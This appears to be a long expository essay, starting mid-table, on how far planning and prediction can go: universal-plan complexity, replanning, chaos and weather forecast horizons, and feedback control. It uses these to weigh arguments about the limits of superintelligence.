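| Up to 1 | 31 | 87.9% | 5 minutes |
| Up to 2 | 466 | 97.8% | 78 minutes |
| Up to 3 | 4,526 | 99.7% | 13 hours |
| Up to 30 | 1.07 billion | 100% | 340 years |

After thirteen hours of preparation, the courier would still meet a situation without a prepared response on about one day in 350. Over 100 days, the chance of at least one such day would be about 25 per cent.

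The result depends on problems being rare and independent. If each of the thirty had an even chance of occurring, all the situations would be equally likely, and preparing for 4,526 of them would cover 0.0004 per cent of days. A courier prepared for at most three problems at once would also be unprepared for a storm that causes ten, though one response to storms might deal with all ten. Onder and Pollack (1997), in *Contingency Selection in Plan Generation*, therefore treat which failures to plan for, and how many, as a key question for planners of this kind.

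### Plans that are both small and fast

Ginsberg's count concerns arbitrary plans, so it left open whether every planning problem with a short description has a compact universal plan. Later theorems addressed this question. In these theorems, a plan is *small* if its size grows no faster than some fixed power, such as the square or cube, of the size of the problem's description. It is *fast* if the time to look up an action is limited in the same way.

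Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, showed that some goals in the blocks world almost certainly have no small, fast universal plan that always takes the fewest possible moves. This is compatible with Blockhead, which isn't designed to minimise moves. Putting all the blocks on the table and then stacking them in order builds a given stack in at most two moves per block, but finding the shortest solution is much harder.

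In *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), Jonsson and Bäckström proved the stronger result that, for some families of problems, no universal plan that is both small and fast can reach the goal, even by a roundabout route, from every state where a solution exists, "unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses".

The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how many layers of "there is" and "for every" they contain. The first level includes NP, the class of questions such as "Is there a route shorter than 50 kilometres?", where anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. A question at the second level might be "Is there a move that works against every reply?", and each higher level adds another layer. The hierarchy would collapse if every question above some level could be rephrased as a question at that level. Most computer scientists believe that it does not collapse, but nobody has proved this.

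The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a planning problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The puzzle is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that at least one condition holds in every clause. 3SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP.

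With n variables, there are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ possible clauses. Jonsson and Bäckström constructed a planning problem in which the planner can do two things:

- set a variable to true or to false, but only if it has not yet been set;
- tick off a clause once one of its conditions holds.

The goal is to tick every possible clause. At the start, no variable is set, and the clauses that do not appear in the formula are already ticked. The planner can reach the goal exactly when the formula has a solution. With n variables, it never needs more than 8n³ + 2n steps (216,060 for 30 variables), because it can tick each clause and set each variable only once.

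All 3SAT formulas with n variables share the same actions and goal and differ only in their starting state, so a single universal plan would have to handle all of them. If that plan were small and fast, any of these formulas could be solved quickly by following the plan from the corresponding state and checking whether it reached the goal. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had proved in 1982 that if, for every n, a short piece of stored information made all 3SAT formulas of that size quick to solve, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

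The theorem holds however long the planner spends preparing the plan and however intelligent it is, even if the plan comes from a source that no computer could imitate. More intelligence beforehand therefore cannot remove the obstacle, which is that the finished plan has to be both small and fast to use.

Dropping either the size or the speed requirement removes this limit. A planner that can be large can store the first step of a shortest solution for every state in a decision tree. With 30 yes-or-no facts about the world, finding the right entry takes only 30 questions, but the tree has about a billion endpoints. A planner that can be slow can instead store a short, general program that searches for a shortest solution from each state and carries out the first step. The program needs only modest memory, but the search may take exponentially long.

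In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström explored another way to keep plans small and fast. In the 3SAT problem, the planner can never unset a variable, so a wrong choice is final. But if every action can be undone, a plan can choose actions at random and will eventually reach any reachable goal, though this may take a very long time. For 30 yes-or-no facts and 60 actions, their upper bound on the average number of steps is about 7 × 10¹⁹, which would take about two million years at a million steps a second. Many problems need far fewer steps. In their experiments, neither a random planner nor Graphplan, an established deterministic one, was consistently faster.

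### When the planner cannot see everything

Planning becomes harder when the planner cannot see everything relevant about the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies problems in which the next state depends on the current state, the chosen action and chance. If the planner always sees the state, it can compute the best policy in time that grows as a fixed power of the number of states. If it sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time.

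They also found that a planner probably cannot carry out the best policy efficiently in these partly observed problems, "even if an arbitrary amount of precomputation is allowed". This anticipated later results on universal plans. With no observations at all, the problem is only NP-complete, because the answer is a single fixed sequence of actions. Observations can improve the result, but they also create many more possible policies.

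*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) showed that finding the best policy of a limited size belongs to a lower complexity class than finding the best policy of any size. The best small policy is still hard to find, and it may be worse than the best policy overall. Accepting a nearly optimal policy doesn't reliably make the search easier either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, for several versions of the problem, probably no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best.

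These results measure difficulty relative to the length of a list of all the states. A planner usually starts from a shorter description, such as a list of n yes-or-no facts, which gives 2ⁿ states. If it cannot see the state, it has to keep track of which states are possible, and there are about 2^(2ⁿ) sets of possible states. Five facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets, while ten give 1,024 states and about 10³⁰⁸ sets.

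Rintanen (2004) proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that these sets cannot be avoided in general. Deciding whether some plan is certain to reach the goal is 2-EXP-complete under partial observation, so the time needed can grow roughly as 2^(2ⁿ). Even with full observation, the problem is hard for EXP, where the time can grow roughly as 2ⁿ. Rintanen notes in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions* that the hardest problems in EXP provably have no fast solution. Unlike the theorem on small and fast plans, this result doesn't rest on an unproved belief about the polynomial hierarchy.

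Planning can become harder when a plan needs only a given probability of success instead of certainty. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) showed in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that if planners have only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed deadline, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, such as 90 per cent. Rintanen explains that worst-case requirements are easier to handle because a planner can check a cost limit separately for each course of events, but has to weigh infinitely many of them together to calculate an average.

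A deadline removes the undecidability, because a planner could in principle compare all the policies that fit within the deadline. The theorem also doesn't rule out finding a plan for a particular problem and proving that it works.

### Replanning

In practice, planners usually prepare for fewer contingencies and *replan*, working out a new plan during execution from the situation actually reached. In *receding-horizon control*, the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead, picks the best sequence of actions and carries out only the first action. It then observes the result and plans again. Jonsson and Bäckström's small but slow universal plan does much the same, but searches all the way to the goal each time.

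Replanning saves work because the planner only has to deal with situations that occur. A courier who makes twenty decisions on a round needs at most twenty plans, not a billion. But each plan takes time, and the time can grow quickly with the horizon. If there are three options at each junction, there are 59,049 possible routes over ten junctions and about 3.5 billion over twenty. At a million routes a second, comparing them takes 0.06 seconds for ten junctions and 58 minutes for twenty. (Route-finding programs avoid this by exploiting the structure of road maps, but not every problem has a structure like that.)

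Because of this growth, a computer a thousand times as fast could look only about six junctions further ahead in the same time. Better judgement helps much more than extra speed. A courier who could immediately rule out one of the three options at each junction would have about a million routes to compare over twenty junctions, and would finish in about one second instead of 58 minutes.

Planning over a short horizon saves time but misses later consequences. Rintanen describes a robot that receives one order at a time to fetch a valuable object. If the object is at the bottom of a hole, the robot will climb in even if it can never get out, because its plan ends when it has the object. One remedy is to require plans that can reach the goal repeatedly. Rintanen proved that, in the worst case, finding such plans is no harder in general than finding plans that reach the goal once.

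Replanning can also keep an agent from ever reaching its goal. In an example adapted from Jonsson and Bäckström, a robot has to press a button, and a nearby lamp is irrelevant to the task. The planner's output is always a plan to switch the lamp, off if it is on and on if it is off, and then press the button. Either plan would work if the robot finished it, but a robot that replans after every action will switch the lamp on and off forever. Always choosing a shortest plan prevents this. Keeping the current plan until something undermines it also works, and it saves planning time.

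The world may change during planning. For example, a baby may move another block before a robot has finished planning its response to the last move. *Incremental planning* reduces the delay by starting the first actions before the rest of the plan is ready, but this commits the planner to those actions sooner.

Many robot systems combine stored reactions with planning during execution. Suppose the courier has prepared for up to two problems at once and can look up a response in a hundredth of a second. On the 2.2 per cent of days with three or more problems at once, the courier needs ten seconds to replan. The average delay is only 0.23 seconds, but the rare long delays matter most. Ten seconds is harmless if the van is parked but far too long if it is skidding, so fast reactions can matter more than good plans.

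### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Most of these theorems concern the worst case. Jonsson and Bäckström require a universal plan to succeed from every state where success is possible, so a plan that failed in one state out of a trillion would not qualify, even though a courier might never encounter that state. Their theorem also describes how plans grow as problems get larger, so it doesn't give a specific plan size for a problem with 30 variables.

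The 3SAT puzzle is hard in the worst case, but Jonsson and Bäckström mention that GSAT, a method that uses random choices, had performed well on such puzzles in tests. By the 2010s, planning programs could also solve most of their field's standard test problems in a few seconds. They still sometimes searched extensively on simple tasks, such as building a single tower from blocks on a table.

Stockfish's chess victories and success on test problems are limited evidence of how well a planner will do in open environments, where nobody has listed the possibilities. An opponent may also deliberately steer a planner towards the cases it handles badly, so failures that would be rare by chance become more common.

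## How far ahead outcomes can be predicted

More memory and computing time ease most of the difficulties of planning for contingencies. They help much less when a plan depends on the future state of a system that magnifies small errors, because the planner may need to know the system's current state more precisely than anyone can measure it.

### Why small errors limit forecasts

A simple process multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten, drops the digit before the decimal point, and repeats. Starting from 0.314159…, it gives 0.14159…, then 0.4159…, then 0.159…. Each step moves the digits one place to the left, so someone who has measured the starting number to six decimal places can partly predict the next five values but cannot predict the sixth.

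The process involves no chance, and the number stays between 0 and 1, but any error in the starting number grows tenfold at each step. This is called *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*. A deterministic, bounded system in which small differences grow exponentially is called *chaotic*.

The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures how fast they grow on average. If two starting states differ by a small amount δ₀, their difference after time t is roughly

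δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt).

For the shifting digits, λ is ln 10, or about 2.3 per step. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, which happens at

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

If the tolerance is as wide as the quantity's ordinary variation, T is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no more accurate than the long-run average.

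How far ahead we can predict grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. In the shifting-digits example, predicting one more step requires ten times the precision, and going from six steps to twelve requires a million times. By contrast, the error of a slow clock grows in proportion to time, so a clock that is ten times as accurate stays within a minute of the right time for ten times as long.

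Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly over time. They guess that exponential growth in computing power has been offset because forecasting gets exponentially harder with each extra day ahead. They describe this pattern as logarithmic returns.

The exponent is a property of the system, so a more intelligent forecaster cannot lower it, but they can estimate the starting state more accurately from the same instruments or build a more accurate model. A more accurate model helps because the formula assumes a perfect one, whereas an imperfect model adds a new error at each step, which then grows like the others.

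### Heninger's pinball

Heninger (2023) applied this reasoning to pinball in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, published by the research group AI Impacts. He simplified the table to a level, frictionless surface with three disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The ball moves at a constant speed and bounces perfectly. The player tries to launch it so that it bounces between the disks for as long as possible.

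Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance apart:

1. If the first ball's path is off-centre by a distance b, it hits the disk where the surface is at an angle θ, and b = R sin θ.
2. The second ball's path is off-centre by b + db, so it hits where the angle differs by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. A bounce changes a ball's direction by 2θ, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ.
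4. They travel at least L to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, this is at least (2L/R) db.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could be heading for the centre of a disk that the other misses.

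Small errors in the ball's starting position grow about fivefold with each bounce, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A thousandfold gain in precision adds only ln 1,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.3 predictable bounces. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Placing it to within an atom's width, a million times more precisely, would add fewer than nine.

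Most of Heninger's assumptions favour the player. He supposes the launch speed and direction are exactly right, and he leaves out friction and the bumpers that kick the ball on a real table. He also uses the smallest growth in error per bounce that the geometry allows.

His lower limit on the initial error is less well supported. He argues that nobody could place the ball more precisely than an atom's width, and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity. But the principle restricts heavy objects much less. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it alone would allow an error as small as around 10⁻¹⁷ m. Heat and the atomic roughness of the ball and disks are better reasons to set the lower limit at an atom's width. The correction makes little difference, though, because an initial error ten million times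 smaller would only raise the prediction limit from about 12 bounces to about 22.

Heninger accepts that some people are much better at pinball than others. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's path, and try to keep it out of the chaotic parts. He finds this rather boring to watch, and suspects that designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos.

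### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Researchers have tried harder to measure the prediction horizon for weather than for any other chaotic system. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. The limit was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

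The meteorologist Edward Lorenz reached a similar figure in 1969 by a different argument. In ordinary chaos, a forecast can extend any number of days ahead if the initial error is small enough. Lorenz's simplified model of turbulence suggested that the atmosphere has a fixed limit, because errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger features. Suppose that removing the errors from large weather systems extends the forecast by five days, removing them from features half that size adds another two and a half, and so on, halving each time. The total never exceeds ten days, however small the features that are corrected. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stricter limit.

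Machine learning has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Conventional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics, whereas the newer ones are neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather. The networks now beat the best conventional programs on many measures of accuracy and use a tiny fraction of the computing power.

Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether one of these networks, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. They compared it with ICON, a conventional model, by running sets of five forecasts from slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021. The differences matched the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere in some sets and were a thousand times smaller in others. With the smaller differences, ICON's forecasts spread apart extremely fast in the first few hours. Pangu-Weather's spread, measured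 by the variance of the winds, only tripled in three days and ended up about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Taken at face value, Pangu-Weather's results would mean that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely.

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), extended the test to six AI models. They tried ten sizes of initial difference and ran the forecasts for 45 days. In ICON, the horizon lengthened steadily as they reduced the differences to about a tenth of today's uncertainty, as the formula predicts. Below that, the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. (The exact figure depends on how much error one tolerates.)

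Several of the AI models showed no levelling off. Others suggested a limit of 15 to 17 days, but that apparent limit came from numerical noise, much of it from the graphics processors that ran them. In two models, the rapid early growth of errors disappeared when they were run on ordinary processors. Selz and Craig concluded that conventional models are more reliable on this question. They suspect that the AI models could not learn the butterfly effect because their training data contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences used in the test.

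Vonich and Hakim draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They asked whether any starting state would have led GraphCast, another AI model, to a good long forecast. For each of 732 start times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the actual weather over the next 14 days and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the current weather, and they reduced the error ten days ahead by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. In a set of 61 forecasts adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

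The method needs to know the weather it is predicting, so these were not ordinary forecasts. The 33-day figure is only one day longer than the period used for the adjustment. In the 14-day set, errors grew at the usual rate after the adjustment period ended and caught up with those of the unadjusted forecasts near day 30. This is consistent with the adjusted forecasts being very accurate on day 14 and then keeping their skill for the usual two weeks.

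The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that the original data understate a tropical circulation, and the average adjustment strengthened it, so some of the improvement seems to be real. Better starting states exist for GraphCast, but nobody has shown how to find them in time to make a forecast.

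Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, suggest why the networks forecast so well while missing the butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. A network can learn how these features affect large weather systems on average without simulating them, so it avoids their rapidly growing errors.

Researchers trained neural networks to forecast a toy system devised by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on complete data came close to reproducing the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on sparse data about the slow variables. The sparsely trained networks had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true system's, so their forecasts were much less sensitive to small errors than the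 system itself, which had not become more predictable.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time had useful skill for 9.3 days. The version that moves forward one hour at a time came closer to reproducing the butterfly effect, but its skill lasted only 2.0 days. The hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each of which adds error. The extra steps probably don't fully explain the difference, because networks in the toy system that never saw the fast variables mostly kept their slow error growth even with very short steps.

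Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Forty years turned out to be enough for useful forecasts. The estimate applied only to one method, which was to search the records for a close match to today's weather. Heninger and Johnson were also too pessimistic when they wrote that simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. In case studies of extreme heat, *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that all but one of the models it compared beat the historical average at 10 to 15 days.

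The evidence still favours a limit of roughly two to three weeks for predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics, mainly because conventional models that represent the small-scale processes explicitly consistently show a limit. This is an estimate from models, and current forecasts are not yet accurate enough to test it directly. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect becomes the main obstacle only once the initial errors fall to about a tenth of their current size. Until then, forecasters can still predict further ahead by reducing those errors, with each halving adding about the same number of days.

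### What stays predictable after the horizon

A system can have different horizons for different quantities. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) expresses the horizon as the information a forecaster has about the present, divided by the rate at which the system makes that information useless. For the shifting digits, six digits divided by one digit per step gives a horizon of six steps. The paper argues that the two-week limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere. Forecasters who only want to predict its large, slow patterns lose information more slowly, so they can predict further ahead.

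An entry on Encyclopedia.pub gives limits for weather prediction of more than 20 days in the tropics and about 22 days for Indian monsoon rainfall. According to Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?*, scientists in Miami estimate that weather forecasts could extend at most around 129 days.

Some quantities stay predictable indefinitely. On Heninger's frictionless table, the ball's speed is the same after a thousand bounces, although nobody can say where the ball is. Slow outside influences, such as the seasons, also keep some outcomes predictable. A forecaster in December cannot say whether it will rain in London on 10 July, but can be confident that July will be warmer than January.

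Averages and frequencies often remain predictable too. For almost every starting number, the value in the digit-shifting example is between 0.3 and 0.4 a tenth of the time, and its long-run average is 0.5. Someone who has lost track of the current value can therefore still bet sensibly on it. Knowing the frequencies is often enough for planning. The courier chose route A knowing that it jams one day in ten, but not whether it would jam that morning.

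Heninger and Johnson point out two exceptions. A chaotic system may be *non-stationary*, meaning its frequencies change unpredictably over time. It may also be *multistable*, meaning it can settle into one of several long-term patterns depending on how it started. If a small difference in the starting state can change which pattern the system settles into, the forecaster may not know which frequencies to use. Even these systems can have some regularities, and Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed.

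### Lawrence's argument about intelligence

In 1814, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the whole future. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that readers often miss the purpose of this example. Laplace went on to stress human ignorance and argue that it is why people need probability. Lawrence divides what the intellect would need into laws, data and computing power, and access to all three is limited.

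Lawrence set out a fuller argument in 2016, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes part of it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting the results of the available actions.
2. The world is too complex to simulate exactly, so any predictor has to use a simplified model.
3. The errors from simplifying accumulate as the prediction reaches further ahead, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation.
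4. There is therefore usually "a time frame ahead of which things become too misty to compute".
5. This places a fundamental limit on the ability to make intelligent decisions.

Lawrence compared this limit to the limit on precision in engineering. Machine tools can make parts far more precisely than human hands can, but no tool is infinitely precise. In a November 2025 post, he went further and called the promise of superintelligence as silly as that of perpetual motion, though he said in a note that he strictly meant a "singularity", or runaway self-improvement. He has not proved that such self-improvement is impossible. In the 2026 post, he asks whether a proof that the laws, data or computation cannot be simplified would rule out an intellect like Laplace's, and says he doesn't know.

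The first four steps are plausible for chaotic systems, and the third closely resembles the horizon formula. The conclusion is also reasonable if it means only that intelligence has some limit, but that leaves open how high the limit is. Lawrence himself wrote in 2016 that it is probably far above human ability. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise argues that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence even if the limits on prediction are real.

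### Three claims about chaos and skill

Arguments from chaos to the limits of intelligence often combine three claims:

- Nobody can forecast certain quantities beyond a certain time.
- Plans that depend on those forecasts fail.
- A planner's skill therefore has a low ceiling.

Physics strongly supports the claim about forecasting, provided that the system is chaotic and the forecaster cannot control it. It is not always easy to check whether a system is chaotic. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave either chaotically or regularly, and nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that people are already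 easy to manipulate, and that humans do it without being superintelligent.

The claim about plans applies to any plan that needs the missing forecast, but "fail" is often too strong a word. Suppose the courier must choose, a month ahead, between a cargo bike and a van for a delivery. The bike costs £20 but has no cover, and rain would do £100 of damage to the parcel. The van costs £60. If it rains on three days in ten, the bike costs £50 on average (20 + 0.3 × 100), so the courier should book it. A perfect forecast would let the courier book the van only for wet days and cut the average to £32. No amount of intelligence can provide that forecast a month ahead, but the plan to use the bike still works on seven days in ten.

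The courier could also look for a plan that doesn't need the forecast. A waterproof cover that adds £5 to each trip would bring the cost to £25 whatever the weather, which is less than the courier would pay with a perfect forecast and no cover. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's post wrote that people deal with the weather partly by predicting it and partly by finding ways to handle whatever comes. Another said that a helpful AI would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

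Chaos puts a low ceiling on skill only if success at the task depends on chaotic quantities further ahead than they can be predicted, and the planner has no good way to avoid them, insure against them or wait until they become predictable. For that ceiling to leave little room above people, human performance must already be close to it. The writer Gwern Branwen has also replied to Heninger that a player can control a ball without predicting its path far ahead.

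All of this holds in Heninger's simplified game if people can already launch the ball nearly as precisely as physics allows. The score is the number of bounces and the player cannot touch the ball after the launch, so the prediction horizon caps the score. In real pinball, the player can use the flippers and choose which parts of the table to play in, so skill makes a large difference even though the ball's path between the bumpers is just as unpredictable.

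Heninger and Johnson argue that intelligence becomes "much less useful" when it cannot improve predictions. They also accept that many tasks leave ample *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that extra ability brings diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens, but whether this happens depends on the tasks as well as on how chaotic the environment is.

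## Fast reaction in place of long-range prediction

Heninger's pinball calculation applies to a ball that nobody touches after the launch. Heninger inferred that people cannot play consistently well if they cannot predict the ball. Gwern Branwen replied that the calculation has no bearing on skill because it includes no player. Gwern also pointed out that the argument would look the same if the calculation had given 1,200 bounces instead of 12, so the conclusion cannot depend on the number. A player who is about to hit the ball again only needs to predict its path until then.

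Gwern claims more broadly that fast control, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. A controller that reacts very fast can manage with crude predictions and weak interventions, because the system cannot go far wrong between corrections. A slower controller needs better predictions, stronger interventions or both.

Sometimes an agent can also avoid the unpredictable part of its environment. In Gwern's example, one action leads somewhere completely chaotic and another always earns the highest possible reward. An agent that takes the rewarding action every time does as well as possible without learning anything about the chaos.

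### Examples of fast control

Skilled pinball players keep the ball in play far beyond the dozen bounces that anyone could forecast. Gwern probably exaggerated in writing that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and are limited mainly by tiredness, because even the best players lose balls in tournaments. But organisers often make tournament machines harder, for example by widening the side lanes where balls drain away, because expert games would otherwise take too long.

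Another example is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to confine a plasma, a gas of charged particles, hot enough for nuclear fusion. Engineers usually stretch the plasma vertically to improve its performance, but this makes it unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, magnetic forces push it further in that direction, and it can hit the wall within milliseconds. Control systems prevent this by adjusting the magnets thousands of times a second. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a neural network that controlled 19 magnetic coils and updated its commands 10,000 times a second. The turbulence inside the plasma stays chaotic and carries heat out, but such systems can control the plasma's position and shape without predicting the turbulence in detail.

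Masatoshi Ishikawa's laboratory at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to recognise the shape that the person's hand is forming, then makes the winning shape so quickly that the person doesn't notice the delay. This is cheating, as Gwern says, but it shows how speed can make a hard prediction unnecessary, in this case predicting what the opponent will choose.

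One of Gwern's examples is Kapitza's pendulum. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but it stays upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough. For a weight on a light 20-centimetre rod, with a pivot that moves one centimetre each way, about 32 vibrations a second are enough. The vibration changes the forces on the pendulum so that the upright position becomes stable. This is open-loop control and not really a case of fast reaction, because there is no sensor. Most unstable systems can't be stabilised this way and need a controller that observes them.

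### Correcting an error that grows fivefold

A simple equation makes the trade-off between prediction, speed and power exact:

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Here x(t) is the ball's distance from its intended path at step t, with a minus sign if it is on the left. The controller chooses the correction u(t). The disturbance w(t) is unpredictable, but its size never exceeds a limit w. The number a is the factor by which an error grows at each step. Errors in Heninger's game grow at least fivefold with each bounce, so take a = 5. (The equation describes pinball only while the errors are small, because a ball that misses a disk altogether goes somewhere quite different.)

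Suppose the ball starts exactly on its path and nobody corrects it. In the worst case, every disturbance pushes it the same way, and it is w from its path after one step, 6w after two, 31w after three and 156w after four. After twelve steps, the equation gives about 61 million times w.

Now suppose the controller measures x(t) before choosing each correction. It can set u(t) = −5x(t), which cancels the growth and leaves x(t + 1) = w(t). The ball then stays within w of its path, so the controller can predict its position to within w any number of bounces ahead, even though it cannot predict any of the disturbances.

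### The data-rate theorem

The controller doesn't need to see the ball's exact position. Suppose it knows only that the ball is somewhere in an interval of width L, and a sensor sends it one of M possible messages at each step:

1. The message tells the controller which of M equal parts of the interval contains the ball, so the remaining uncertainty is L/M.
2. The controller chooses its correction as though the ball were in the middle of that part.
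3. By the next step, the uncertainty has grown fivefold and the disturbance has added up to w at each end. The new width is 5L/M + 2w.

With five messages, the new width is L + 2w, so the uncertainty grows without limit. With six, the width settles at 12w and the ball stays within 6w of its path. Eight messages, or three bits, keep the ball within about 2.7w.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proves that the smallest sufficient number of messages is always one more than a, rounded down to a whole number. For a = 5, that is six. The proof also covers disturbances with no maximum size, provided very large ones are rare enough. The controller just described would lose the ball after one unexpectedly large disturbance. The paper's controller regularly checks whether the system is still in the expected range. If it isn't, the controller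 stops making corrections and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the system again.

A choice between M equally likely messages carries log₂ M bits of information. If the number of possible messages can vary from step to step, the controller needs an average of just over log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per step. This is an instance of the *data-rate theorem*. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2005), in *Feedback Stabilization over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, give the general version, which Girish Nair and Robin Evans had proved. If a linear system has several independent errors that grow by factors φ₁, φ₂ and so on, a controller can stabilise it over an error-free digital channel if and only if the data rate R satisfies

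R > log₂|φ₁| + log₂|φ₂| + …

Errors that shrink by themselves don't count towards the sum. *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* (Nair, Evans and colleagues, 2004) extended the result to nonlinear systems. It showed that a system generates information at a definite rate, and that control is possible only if the channel can carry information at least that fast.

The same 2.3 bits per bounce limit the forecaster. To predict 12 bounces of an untouched ball, a player needs to know its starting position to about 28 bits more precision than the final prediction requires. A thousand bounces would take 2,322 extra bits, or about 700 decimal digits, more than any measurement of a physical object can supply. The controller needs about as many bits over a thousand bounces, but it can collect them a few at a time while the ball is moving, so it can keep controlling the ball long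 after a forecast has become worthless.

### The cost of delay

The controller has had two advantages so far. Its corrections take effect immediately, and they can be as large as it likes.

Delay in correcting errors does more harm when they grow quickly. If each correction takes effect two steps late, a disturbance of size w can grow to 5w and then 25w. By then, two newer disturbances may have added 5w and w, so the ball can be 31w from its path. With a delay of three steps, it can be 156w away.

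*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives a formula that combines delay with limited information. For a = 5, it gives the following worst-case distances, in multiples of w, when the controller makes the best possible use of its measurements:

| Extra steps before a correction acts | Exact measurement | Eight messages | Six messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 14.3 | 31 |
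| 2 | 31 | 72.7 | 156 |
| 3 | 156 | 364.3 | 781 |

One extra step of delay increases the error as much as replacing an exact measurement with six messages. A better sensor cannot make up for a long delay, because even an exact sensor leaves an error of 31w after two extra steps of delay. Each step of advance warning, however, cancels one step of delay.

Suppose the ball travels at one metre a second between disks five centimetres apart. It bounces every twentieth of a second, so a human player with a reaction time of a fifth of a second responds four bounces late. If each disturbance is at most a hundredth of a millimetre, the ball can stray nearly 8 millimetres before the player's correction takes effect. A machine that responds before the next bounce could limit the deviation to a hundredth of a millimetre.

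A controller with a delay also has to predict. Suppose the controller multiplies the last distance it measured by −5, and each correction acts one step late. A ball that starts 1 millimetre off its path is then 5 millimetres away, then 20, 75 and 275. If the multiplier is −k instead, then x(t + 1) = 5x(t) − k·x(t − 1), apart from the disturbance, and for every k the error eventually grows at least 2.5-fold per step.

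The controller can compensate for the delay by predicting where the ball will be when its correction arrives. It multiplies the current distance by five, adds the correction already on its way, and bases its next correction on the result. This prediction is wrong by at most w, so the ball stays within 6w of its path. With a delay of two steps, the controller must predict two steps ahead, and its prediction may be wrong by up to 6w.

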